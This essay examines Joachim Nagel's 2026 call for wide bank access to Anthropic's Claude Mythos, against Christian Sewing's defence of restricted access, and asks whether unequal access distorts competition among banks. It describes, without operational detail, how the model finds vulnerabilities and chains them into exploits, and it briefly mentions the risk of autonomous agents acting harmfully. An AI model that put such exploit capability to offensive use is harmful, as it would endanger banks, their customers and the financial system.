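# Joachim Nagel's call for wide bank access to Claude Mythos, and the case for limiting it

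## Mythos, the banks that had it, and the banks that did not

Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos) is a general-purpose AI language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It is unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how an attacker could use them. Anthropic did not offer it to the public. It gave access to a few dozen selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before models of similar ability became common. By 20 April several large American banks had Mythos, while senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no financial institution there that did.

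Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, told a conference in Rome on 21 April that "all relevant institutions" should have access to technology like Mythos, as The Star reported in *Mythos access must be granted on level playing field, Nagel says* (2026). A day earlier, Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, had said it was right to limit access for now.

### From flaw to patch

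A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system, and a patch is a software update that fixes the vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities remain in widely used programs for years without causing harm, because few people have the skill to find them and fewer can turn them into exploits.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security researchers use the model to find vulnerabilities. They place a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. The model first ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that takes in raw data from the internet may get a 5. The researchers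 then run many copies of the model in parallel, giving each a different file and essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability. Each copy reads the code, picks out a place where something might go wrong, runs the program to check, and repeats this as often as it needs to. It then either states that it found no bug or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the fault and an exploit that demonstrates it. Another copy of the model then screens out reports that are correct but trivial.

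After that, people do the work, and it goes more slowly. Professional reviewers check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the maintainers, the people responsible for the program. The maintainers write a patch, and everyone who runs the program then has to install it.

One of the flaws that went through this whole sequence was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that many organisations use to run firewalls. Mythos found a 27-year-old vulnerability that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

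Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so any machine without the update becomes an easier target than before. Security specialists call the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap.

An attacker with the same model could follow the first half of the sequence, up to the exploit, and stop there. Carlini and colleagues say that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, and that Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically for this work. They say the improvements that help the model patch flaws also help it exploit them.

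### How capable the model was in April 2026

Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could find vulnerabilities but rarely exploit them. Given flaws it had found in one part of the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, they counted 181 working exploits. They also reported thousands of further vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in other software. Outsiders could check few of these, because Anthropic withheld the details of flaws that nobody had yet patched. The claim has some support from contractors who reviewed a sample of 198 reports by hand and, in 89% of them, gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

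Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos's hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete an exercise at that level. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

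The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones. It had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A large bank is presumably well defended, at least at its best-guarded points, so the result applies more to its neglected systems than to its defences as a whole. These figures describe the model as of April 2026, and Anthropic has since released newer versions.

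### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model's skill at exploitation as a main reason for holding it back. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's greatest worry from its internal tests was Mythos's ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. Users did not need to be experts to get exploits from the model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

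Timing also mattered, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found when Anthropic announced it. With a general release, anyone could have searched for the same flaws while nearly all of them were unpatched. Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but they concede that attackers could have the advantage at first if AI companies release such models carelessly.

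The programme was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All of them make or maintain technology that others use, except JPMorganChase, the largest American bank. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the whole April group at roughly 50.

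Members could run Mythos on their own and open-source software. They reached it through Anthropic's service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. After that, members paid $25 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) of input and $125 per million of output. That was five times the price of Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best widely available model that spring, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

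An organisation outside the programme could therefore still benefit from it. When Mythos found a flaw in a common operating system or browser, the patch went to every user of that product. But banks outside the programme lacked direct access, so their staff could not run the model on their own systems. This matters most for software that a bank has written or adapted for itself, because no outside partner is likely to be searching that code.

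### Which banks had access around 20 April

JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic had publicly named. The other names come from the banks themselves and from unnamed sources. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, Reuters) collects most of them. Ted Pick, chief executive of Morgan Stanley, and David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, told analysts on earnings calls in mid-April that their banks had the model. Executives at Bank of New York Mellon did the same, according to S&P Global (2026). The evidence is weaker for Bank of America and Citigroup. In each case, one person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the bank was testing Mythos internally. The Bank of America source added that the bank had belonged to Glasswing from the start.

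That makes six banks, all American. Some banks without access were already asking whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage.

Several senior people in banking and regulation told Sims and colleagues that they were not aware of any European financial institution with access. A European bank may still have had it without their knowing, because if the source on Bank of America was right, a bank could be in the programme for weeks without any public word of it. But supervisors were in close contact with banks about Mythos at the time and would probably have heard. Reuters also reported on 21 April that Anthropic planned to extend access to European banks soon, which fits the view that they did not yet have it.

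### Why banks find old systems hard to patch

Mythos was a leading topic around the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings in Washington that month, and officials in the United States, Canada and Britain met bankers to discuss it. Much of their concern was about legacy IT, the old software and hardware that a bank still depends on and finds hard to replace or update.

Banks run modern tools that are built on and connected to decades-old programs. In Reuters' *Analysis-AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic's Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026), TJ Marlin, head of the security firm Guardrail Technologies, said that a model able to examine all of these systems together could find weaknesses nobody had discovered. Banks also tend to buy from the same few suppliers. They use the same products to take on customers, check identities and handle transactions, so a flaw in one product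 can expose many banks at once.

European supervisors had raised the problem before Mythos existed. In the speech *Information and Communications Technology resilience and reliability*, Montagner (2025), a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, observed that many banks still relied on legacy systems that worked but were inflexible and hard to integrate with newer ones.

Patching such systems is difficult. Some of the software is so old that its maker no longer supports it, so a patch is unlikely and the bank has to upgrade or replace the product. Installing a patch may mean taking a system offline, but customers expect payments and cash machines to work at all hours. A hurried change can also cause an outage, so banks normally test updates before installing them. Some of the software belongs to suppliers, and the bank has to wait for them to patch it.

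Early experience at the American banks shows how the model added to the strain. Sources told Reuters that by mid-May Mythos was finding hundreds to thousands of vulnerabilities of low to moderate severity. Because Mythos was good at chaining minor weaknesses into a serious one, the banks could no longer treat these as minor. In some cases they were patching within days flaws that they might previously have left for weeks. Two of the sources expected that banks might have to take systems offline more often.

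Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, acknowledged the difficulty in a July letter to the chief executives of the euro area's large banks. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) called for faster patching without destabilising operations. She also asked banks to replace or update legacy technology, and to protect it with additional controls where replacement is not feasible. For instance, a bank can leave an old flaw in place but make it harder to reach by dividing its network into segments, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others.

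### The offices of Nagel and Sewing

The Bundesbank shares the supervision of German banks with the European Central Bank (ECB) and BaFin, Germany's Federal Financial Supervisory Authority. According to the Bundesbank's *Cooperation in the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, the ECB has the final say on significant banks, broadly those that have at least €30 billion in assets or are among the three largest in their country. Deutsche Bank, the biggest in Germany, is one of them. Joint teams from all three authorities do the daily work on these banks. BaFin and the Bundesbank directly supervise the other 1,400 or so German banks.

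The Bundesbank does most of the practical work of supervising German banks. Its staff evaluate banks' accounts and audit reports and inspect banks on site, while BaFin is responsible for formal legal acts, according to the Bundesbank's *Cooperation with the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority*. The Bundesbank therefore sees a good deal of how German banks run their systems, but it had no power to give any of them Mythos because Anthropic chose who could use the model.

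Nagel has been president of the Bundesbank since January 2022. The term is normally eight years, and the federal government cannot give the bank instructions. He also has a seat and a vote on the ECB's Governing Council, which sets monetary policy for the euro area. He has relevant experience too. According to the Bundesbank's profile *Professor Joachim Nagel*, he was responsible at various times for information technology and banking supervision as a member of its executive board between 2010 and 2016.

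Sewing has run Deutsche Bank since April 2018 and has been president of the Association of German Banks, a lobby group, since July 2021, according to the association's profile *Christian Sewing*. Reports of his remarks on 20 April mostly identify him as the head of Deutsche Bank, but Bloomberg Law's *German Banks Aren't Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026) notes that he was speaking as head of the association. Its members include banks far smaller than Deutsche Bank, and it had just set up a working group to advise those smaller banks in particular on defending themselves.

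## What Nagel and Sewing said

Sewing spoke first, on Monday 20 April. By then, German banks had begun discussing Mythos with the authorities, including the Bundesbank and BaFin, according to Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities*. The mood was calmer than in the United States, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called leading Wall Street bankers to a meeting at short notice. According to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bafin warnt Banken vor Risiken durch neues KI-Modell*, people in German finance said there had been no such emergency meeting in Germany or at European level. Banks and authorities instead discussed Mythos in their regular talks.

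BaFin had told financial firms to be ready to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities quickly. Two large German banks, Commerzbank and DZ Bank, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that they were not using Mythos. Deutsche Bank would not comment on individual suppliers or models.

### Sewing's remarks of 20 April

Sewing's comments to journalists were mostly reassuring. According to Reuters' *Deutsche Bank CEO says 'everyone' trying to access Anthropic's Mythos*, he said that banks were in close contact with European supervisors about Mythos. He said the model was not causing panic or setting off alarm bells, but banks had to keep it in mind in their day-to-day risk management, and were doing so. He added that banks were prepared and that this was something they had to live with. Bloomberg's report in The Star also quoted him as saying that European banks had done a "tremendous amount of work" on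 their cyber defences in recent years.

Barclays chief C. S. Venkatakrishnan had sounded more worried than Sewing. He said in Washington three days earlier that Mythos was a serious threat to the global banking system. Sewing sounded more like European supervisors, who told Reuters they were not yet overly concerned.

Sewing said that everyone was of course trying to get access, "but I also think it's right that access is limited for now". In Bloomberg's version, he called it "entirely appropriate that this access remains restricted for the time being". The wording probably differs because each newsroom translated his German separately.

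Sewing's one reason, reported only by Bloomberg, was that the restriction would prevent an inadvertent slide into "over-generalisation", which could make the problem worse. The word is odd in English, and Bloomberg does not quote him explaining it. He probably meant that access would become general. If everyone who wants the model can have it, attackers are more likely to get it too. If so, his reason is a short version of Anthropic's own case for Project Glasswing. He could also have meant sweeping conclusions about AI drawn from a single model, but limiting access would do little to prevent those. He did not say how many users would be too many, or what would have to happen before the group could grow.

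Sewing was defending a restriction that kept out banks he represented while some of their American competitors had the model, and people who speak against their own interest are usually more believable. But he was there as head of a lobby group, and his message that day was that German banks were well prepared. He could hardly have said that and then demanded urgent access to a tool they lacked. His remark is good evidence that he did not want to sound alarmed, but weaker evidence that he had looked into the harm from waiting and found it small.

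The association's practical response was the working group to guide smaller banks on their defences. Even without access to the model, a small bank that buys most of its software can learn from such guidance which updates are urgent and what to ask its suppliers. Reuters reported that a German banking association, presumably Sewing's, would meet about Mythos that same Monday.

Little is known about what the working group did afterwards. On 24 June the association helped hold a webinar for financial institutions called "Claude Mythos and co.", at which BaFin, the national cybersecurity authority and several institutions gave their views. According to Bank-Verlag's *Managing Cyber Risks in the Era of Powerful AI Models* (2026), BaFin's main message was that cyber incidents remain a priority for supervisors because they can spread quickly from one institution to the wider financial system. It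 is unclear whether the working group was involved in the webinar, but it offered the sort of guidance Sewing had described.

### Where Mythos came in Nagel's speech

Nagel spoke the next day at the International Economic Symposium in Rome. His keynote, *Already Here, Not Yet Everywhere* (Nagel, 2026), discussed how AI might affect growth, inflation and financial stability. He opened with the science fiction writer William Gibson's remark that the future is already here but not very evenly distributed. AI seemed to him a good example because its abilities are clear but its effect on economic statistics is still faint.

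Much of the speech was about growth and inflation. Nagel cited OECD estimates that rapid adoption of AI could add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 countries over the next decade, but warned that such figures were highly uncertain. He was undecided about AI's effect on inflation. Higher productivity could lower firms' costs, but investment and demand for electricity could push prices up.

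He then turned to financial stability. One of his concerns was that many banks would rely on the same few AI suppliers. If those banks use similar models to decide who gets a loan, they may all cut lending at the same time, and by more than usual, when the economic outlook worsens. A failure at one large supplier could also disrupt many banks at once.

Nagel discussed Mythos last among these risks, in one paragraph of six sentences. He began with the danger that autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could behave harmfully. He said the discussion around Mythos showed how crucial it was to identify and reduce such risks early. He described Mythos as a model that "appears capable" of quickly finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in financial institutions' software. He called it a double-edged sword because people could use it to improve security systems or to attack them.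 "We must prevent the misuse of this technology," he said, adding that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions". He then turned to Europe's place in the global AI race and did not mention Mythos again.

The steps in Nagel's argument do not quite follow from one another. He started with misbehaving agents, but his image of a double-edged sword and both of his demands are about what people choose to do with the model. An AI agent that does harm on its own is a different danger from a person who uses a model to break into a bank. Giving more banks access would do nothing about an agent that goes wrong by itself.

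His call for access is also in some tension with what he had just said about suppliers. If all relevant banks relied on Mythos to check their systems, they would depend on one American company and might all miss the same flaws. Nagel did not discuss this. He could reply that a shared tool is better than none, or that banks should use several.

### What the wording covers

Nagel did not define "relevant institutions". The phrase appears in a paragraph about the financial sector, so he most likely meant financial institutions. His concern about competitive distortion applies only to firms that compete with one another, so it does not cover a supervisor that might want to use Mythos to understand the threat.

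It is still unclear which banks he had in mind. He could have meant the few whose failure would endanger the financial system, every bank that writes some of its own software, or every bank in Germany. The choice matters a great deal for his other demand. A few dozen large banks with big security departments could probably keep the model under control, but with thousands of users it would be much harder to rule out a careless or dishonest employee.

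The phrase "such technology" covers more than one model. BaFin had already said it expected other companies to present similar systems, and Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley had told analysts that "there will be other competitive products", as Sims and colleagues reported. A bank that lacked Mythos but could use an equally good rival would have what Nagel asked for. If the rival were clearly weaker, the bank could still complain of a distortion.

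He was also vague about access itself. The natural meaning is direct access, with a bank's own staff running the model, but he did not say so. The only limit he put on access was the word "relevant". He also did not say whom the demand was addressed to, who should pay, what security conditions a bank should meet, or by when it should get the model. He joined his two demands with the words "at the same time" but did not explain how to meet both.

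### What the press added

Several reports of the speech changed its meaning. A Reuters story by Balazs Koranyi opened with Nagel calling for "all institutions" to have Mythos, but further down quoted him as saying "all relevant institutions". Anyone who read only the opening would have thought he wanted far wider access than he had asked for.

Koranyi's opening also presents access as a way to keep the playing field even and avoid misuse. In the speech, Nagel tied access only to competition and made preventing misuse a separate demand. Wide access could arguably reduce the harm from misuse, because more defenders would find and patch their flaws before attackers reached them. Nagel may well believe this, but he did not say it in Rome.

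Another version of the story, Reuters' *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns* (2026), drew on the same two sentences as Koranyi's but led with the danger. Its headline alone would have made Nagel seem like an advocate of caution, while Koranyi's opening made him sound like an advocate of openness.

Bloomberg's report, which The Star carried, presented the speech as an objection to keeping Mythos for a "select club" of big American corporations. Nagel did not use that phrase, and he did not say in his paragraph on Mythos who had the model. The interpretation is still reasonable, because immediately afterwards he said that AI development was increasingly concentrated and compared the 40 notable AI models that American institutions produced in 2024 with Europe's three. Judging by the order of his remarks, he was probably thinking of American and European banks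 when he spoke of competition.

The warnings about banks' legacy IT are useful background, but they came from reporters. Koranyi placed a sentence about fears for these systems between two quotations from Nagel, and a German report by Reuters followed his remarks with the point that partly outdated technology makes banks especially vulnerable. Nagel's text mentions "old systems" only in a passage on productivity, where he explained that firms at first add new technology to what they already have.

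The only reason Nagel gave for wide access was competition. He also said that identifying risks early is crucial and that the model could improve security systems. But he did not make the most obvious security argument for giving banks Mythos, which is that they have old, tangled software that nobody else is likely to check.

### Where they disagreed

Sewing made his remarks before Nagel's speech, so he could not have been responding to it. Nagel could have read Sewing's remarks before he spoke, but his text doesn't mention them or the banking association. Comparing the two statements can therefore suggest a debate that the men did not have.

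Nagel and Sewing agreed on a good deal. Nagel said outright that misuse must be prevented, and Sewing's worry about "over-generalisation" was probably about misuse too. Neither asked Anthropic to release Mythos to the public. Strictly speaking, their statements are compatible with giving the model to a small group in April and to all relevant institutions later, since Sewing did not say that banks should never have it and Nagel did not say that they should all have it at once.

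The two men disagreed about the period before access widens. Sewing was content for the limits to stay for now, although some American banks had Mythos and his members, as far as anyone knew, did not. Nagel's reason for wider access makes that harder to accept. If Mythos gives a bank an advantage over competitors that lack it, later access would not make up for the months they spent without it. How far apart the two men were depends on how long Sewing meant by "for now" and how soon Nagel wanted access to widen, and neither gave a date. Both might have accepted a wait of a few weeks, but a year would have been hard to reconcile with Nagel's argument.

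They also focused on different features of the limit, Sewing on how many organisations had the model and Nagel on whether competitors were treated alike. A small group that included comparable banks from both sides of the Atlantic would have partly satisfied both. Excluding every bank would also have removed the distortion, but Nagel asked for access for all. He presumably thought that banks could use the model to defend themselves, even though he based his case on competition.

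Nagel, a supervisor, wanted banks to have the new tool, while Sewing, a banker, urged restraint, the reverse of what one might have expected. Europe's central bankers did not all share Nagel's view. Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, praised the restricted release.

### Later statements

No later remark by either man on access to Mythos has turned up. Nagel discussed AI again in an interview with Handelsblatt, some time after the ECB's meeting at the end of April, but banks' access did not come up. Exuzidis and Reccius, in *Inflation, pensions and the digital euro*, asked him what AI was doing to inflation. He answered that huge investments were driving up prices and that any relief from higher productivity was not yet visible in the data. Michael Theurer, his colleague on the Bundesbank's executive board, gave a separate interview that bears more directly on access.

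In October, Nagel gave a speech on a closely related subject, how European banks compare with their American rivals. He said they were falling behind for structural reasons, and blamed a fragmented single market and complex regulation, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Bundesbank-Präsident fordert stärkere Finanzmarktintegration* (2026). The agency's summary does not mention Mythos or access to AI models. According to the summary, he called for closer integration of Europe's financial markets and simpler banking rules, including a lighter regime for smaller banks.

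## Does unequal access distort competition between banks?

Koranyi reported that Nagel, in his Rome speech, wanted wide access to avoid "competitive distortions". Nagel did not explain how a security tool could distort competition between banks, but the idea is plausible, because a bank that finds and fixes its flaws early may have fewer break-ins and outages than its competitors. Whether that advantage distorts competition depends on where it came from and whether it is big enough to move business from one bank to another.

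### What counts as a distortion

A competitive distortion is an advantage that a firm gets from unequal conditions rather than from its own performance. One test is whether the firm's lead would disappear if every competitor had faced the same conditions.

For unequal access to distort competition, the banks also have to be competing for the same customers. JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank both lend to large companies and trade for them, so an advantage for one can hurt the other. A savings bank in a small Bavarian town has few customers JPMorgan would want, so it loses little if JPMorgan's software becomes safer.

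Bankers usually mean equal rules when they call for a "level playing field". In *Chair's View* (Kelly, 2026), Kenneth Kelly, chair of the American Bankers Association, uses American football to complain that lightly regulated competitors start every possession on the 50-yard line while banks start on their own 25. European central bankers use the phrase in the same way. The heads of the German, French, Italian and Spanish central banks once asked the European Commission to compare its banking rules with those of other major jurisdictions for the sake of a level playing field, according to the Irish Examiner's *Central bankers want EU financial regulations eased to 'level playing field'*.

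A dispute over the Basel standards, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, shows how such a distortion arises. The EU began applying most of the latest standards in January 2025, before other major jurisdictions had done so. Eurofi (2025), a think tank on European financial services, published an article arguing that this put EU banks at a disadvantage in trading. Any such disadvantage came from the difference in rules, not from cheating or better trading by banks elsewhere. The EU was able to soften the effect by delaying its rules on trading risk for a year, but it had no similar option with Mythos because Anthropic decided who could use it.

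A bank that has spent ten years hiring security engineers and replacing old systems will be safer than one that has not, and competition is supposed to reward that. The same is true of a bank that buys an expensive tool its competitors could also buy. A lead gained through Mythos is different, because in April 2026 a bank could not buy the model at any price unless Anthropic gave it access.

In practice the two kinds of advantage mix. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, a Glasswing partner, told Reuters that his team had to build a methodology around the model and spent a weekend working out how best to use it before looking for bugs. A bank with good engineers will therefore get more out of Mythos than a bank without them, and that extra benefit is earned even if the bank did nothing to deserve access.

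Abuse of dominance is a narrower, legal idea. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company that dominates a market to abuse its position. The treaty's examples include one close to this dispute, in which a dominant supplier puts some trading partners at a competitive disadvantage by offering them worse terms for equivalent transactions. To bring such a case against Anthropic, the European Commission would have to define the market, show that Anthropic dominated it, and answer the company's likely defence that it restricted access for safety reasons. Dominance would be hard to show because OpenAI was offering European banks a similar model within weeks. In his reported remarks, Nagel did not accuse Anthropic or any bank of breaking the law, and his argument does not depend on it, because conditions can be unequal even when everyone has acted lawfully.

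### What has to be true for Nagel to be right

Nagel stated his conclusion without the steps that lead to it. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. Mythos gives a bank a real security advantage.
2. That advantage affects competition, through costs, outages, customers' trust or supervisors' judgement.
3. A bank without access cannot get the same advantage in some other way.
4. Anthropic did not choose banks because they had earned access or needed it most.

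All four have to hold, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### How much safer the banks became

The American banks' hurried patching in May showed that they had found things to fix. Sources told Reuters that the model was particularly good at finding flaws in both proprietary and open-source code. A senior bank regulator said it was as powerful as expected.

Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and the banks disclosed very little. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs said in April that his bank was "supplementing" its cyber and infrastructure resilience, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026). In early June the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the heads of large American banks, complaining that the banks had not briefed the committee.

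Technology companies have been more open about their results. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan's asset management arm, reports in *Patchmageddon* (2026) that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. That was more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. He also reports that Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries much of their traffic, found 2,000 bugs in a month, 400 of them of high or critical severity. No bank appears to have published comparable figures. Given these results, the model is probably useful to banks too, but the size of their gain is unknown.

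The advantage was probably smaller than the numbers of flaws suggest, because a shortage of known flaws is not what holds most organisations back. Cembalest reports that in roughly 60% of breaches a patch already existed when the attacker got in, and that about 40% of cyberattacks rely on phishing and other ways of tricking people. Mythos does not make an employee less likely to open a malicious attachment. A bank that installs every patch promptly could well be safer than one that has Mythos and a long queue of repairs. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, also played down the change, telling analysts in April that the latest models were part of a continuum the bank had been dealing with for a long time, according to S&P Global.

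### From safer systems to more business

Central banks treat security as part of competitiveness. The Eurosystem (2026), made up of the ECB and the euro area's national central banks, wrote in an April reply to the European Commission that banks' competitiveness also depends on their resilience. According to S&P Global, Sergio Ermotti, chief executive of the Swiss bank UBS, told analysts that cyber risk was now as important as credit and market risk. Neither statement indicates how much business a bank gains by being safer.

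In the short run, Mythos raised costs for the banks that had it, because they had to pay for the extra repairs. A bank without the model had none of that work in May, but it will have to make the same repairs if it gets the model later. Waiting mainly leaves the bank less safe in the meantime, which costs it money only if somebody attacks.

Customers cannot see how many flaws a bank has fixed, but they notice when its app stops working or money goes missing. Finanz Informatik (2026), the IT provider of Germany's savings banks, tells its clients that it strengthens them in the competition for digitally minded customers and secures trust. That is a supplier's marketing, though a large company choosing a bank to handle its payments may well ask about security.

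Supervisors can see more of a bank's IT than customers can. If they find it weak, they can order repairs or require more capital, which makes lending more expensive. Access to Mythos may have affected supervision in the United States. A summary on ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, says regulators paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks while the banks dealt with the risks Mythos had exposed. This report is second-hand, and it does little to prove favouritism, since the regulators were making room for extra work.

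Banks also cooperate on security more than on most things, because an attack on one bank can frighten customers of all of them. The large American banks shared information about their findings with smaller ones. But Cembalest warns that companies may guard what they know about threats as a competitive advantage, leaving the best detection methods with firms large enough to afford them.

No bank, supervisor or researcher appears to have published a measurement of the commercial effect of access to Mythos. JPMorgan's results are weak evidence of one. Its adjusted revenue rose 15% to $58.02 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but chief executive Jamie Dimon credited a particularly favourable environment and busy markets, according to Bowman (2026) in *ii view*. On the earnings call, JPMorgan Chase (2026) attributed strong growth in corporate and institutional deposits to its franchise, deal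 wins and lending conditions.

The lack of a measured effect is only weak evidence that there was none, because the benefit of better security, like that of insurance, shows when something goes wrong. If no serious attack hits the banks without Mythos, their accounts will look the same as if they had had it.

### Whether banks could get the same thing elsewhere

Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, said in an interview that banks understood the threat but, without access to Mythos, could not test which vulnerabilities it would find (Canepa, 2026, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). His point about testing is strongest for a bank's own code. He also feared that businesses could come to depend on help from the state.

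Banks had partial substitutes for Mythos. S&P Global reported that the Dutch bank ING was working with suppliers that had Mythos, and that UBS was in close contact with technology partners testing it. Anthropic offered a separate scanning tool, Claude Security, to a wider group of organisations. In May OpenAI offered European banks its GPT-5.5 model, which Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* described as a close replacement. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5, like Mythos, did very well on its simulated network attack.

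Even much smaller models could do part of the job. The security company Aisle took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised and gave the relevant code to eight small, cheap models. All eight detected the best-known flaw, according to Cembalest. But Aisle had already isolated the relevant code. A bank would have to find it among millions of lines, which is much of the work.

By July banks could also use Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Cembalest wrote that JPMorgan had found the model's cyber abilities to be on a par with the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. A European bank might hesitate to use it, but could no longer say that nothing similar existed. The claim that excluded banks had no alternative was fairly strong when Nagel spoke in April and became weaker within weeks, although a bank that started in May or July had still lost time.

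### The complaint about JPMorgan

Besides the European banks, some other banks without access asked whether it should be broader and whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. A source told Sims and colleagues that the subject was likely to come up with the US Treasury, but it is unclear whether anyone raised it. The source did not name the banks, but they were probably American, since they meant to go to the Treasury. JPMorgan declined to comment, and neither the Treasury nor Anthropic responded immediately.

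JPMorgan's lead over its largest rivals was short. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that at least four of them were also testing the model by 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced it, with encouragement from Trump administration officials. If Bank of America was in the programme from the start, as one source said, JPMorgan was never the only bank with access. The complaint about unequal access makes more sense from a bank that was still waiting for the model.

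Two considerations help explain why JPMorgan got Mythos before a small bank in Ohio. A company that thinks its model is dangerous has reason to start with customers who can keep it secure, and the biggest banks have large security teams. The biggest banks also do the most damage if they fail.

Deutsche Bank and BNP Paribas are also large, write their own software and matter to the financial system, so these traits do not explain why six American banks had Claude Mythos and, as far as anyone knew, no European bank did. Their exclusion had little to do with how well they were run or how badly they needed the model. This is the best-supported part of Nagel's argument.

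### An example with 100 flaws

How much the excluded banks lost depends a good deal on whose software the flaws are in. In an invented example, Bank A and Bank B each have 100 flaws that Mythos could find, but only Bank A has Mythos. Seventy of each bank's flaws are in software that both banks use, such as operating systems and open-source components, and the other 30 are in code the bank wrote itself.

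The makers of the shared software find the 70 flaws, with or without Mythos, and release patches. Both banks install the patches, which leaves each with 30 flaws in its own code. Bank A then searches its code and fixes its 30. Bank B still has its 30, and no supplier will send it a patch for them.

| Stage | Flaws left at Bank A | Flaws left at Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After patches to shared software | 30 | 30 |
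| After Bank A searches its own code | 0 | 30 |

Bank A may also have a temporary lead on the 70 flaws. If it finds one before the maker has a patch ready, it can protect the affected system while Bank B remains exposed. That lead ends when Bank B installs the patch, so Bank A's lasting advantage comes from the 30.

If Bank B can find 20 of its 30 flaws with another model, the gap shrinks to 10. If it is slow to install patches, some of the 70 will remain too, but that is the bank's own fault. Attackers usually cannot read a bank's private code, so the 30 are harder for them to find, but an intruder already inside the network may get the code.

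A split of 70 to 30 is plausible. Cembalest cites an estimate that ready-made open-source parts make up about 77% of the code in commercial applications. But their share of the flaws may differ from their share of the code, and a bank with decades-old programs in COBOL, an early business programming language, may have far more than 30 flaws of its own.

### Small banks and other firms

The example also suggests that the European banks with most to lose from not having the model were large ones with a great deal of their own software. A small bank that buys all its software has no code of its own to search. In the invented numbers, all 100 of its flaws are in shared products, and it depends on its suppliers to fix them.

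Many small banks are in that position. CSBS's *Adapting to the Digital Age* reports a survey in which over half of the American community banks that responded relied exclusively on their main provider of core banking software, which keeps accounts and processes transactions. One such provider, Jack Henry, serves 21% of American banks, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers*. Germany's savings banks use Finanz Informatik. Giving Mythos to such a provider could help small banks more than giving it to each of them, so Nagel's "relevant institutions" might sensibly include some firms that are not banks.

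If Europe's largest banks alone got the model, they would catch up with JPMorgan but might pull ahead of mid-sized European competitors that also write their own software. By Nagel's reasoning, that would be a new distortion. Opening access to all of these banks would not make them equal either. Sources told Reuters that smaller banks were held back by the model's cost and a lack of processing power. But a high price that is the same for everyone is not a distortion in the sense used here, even if it favours large banks.

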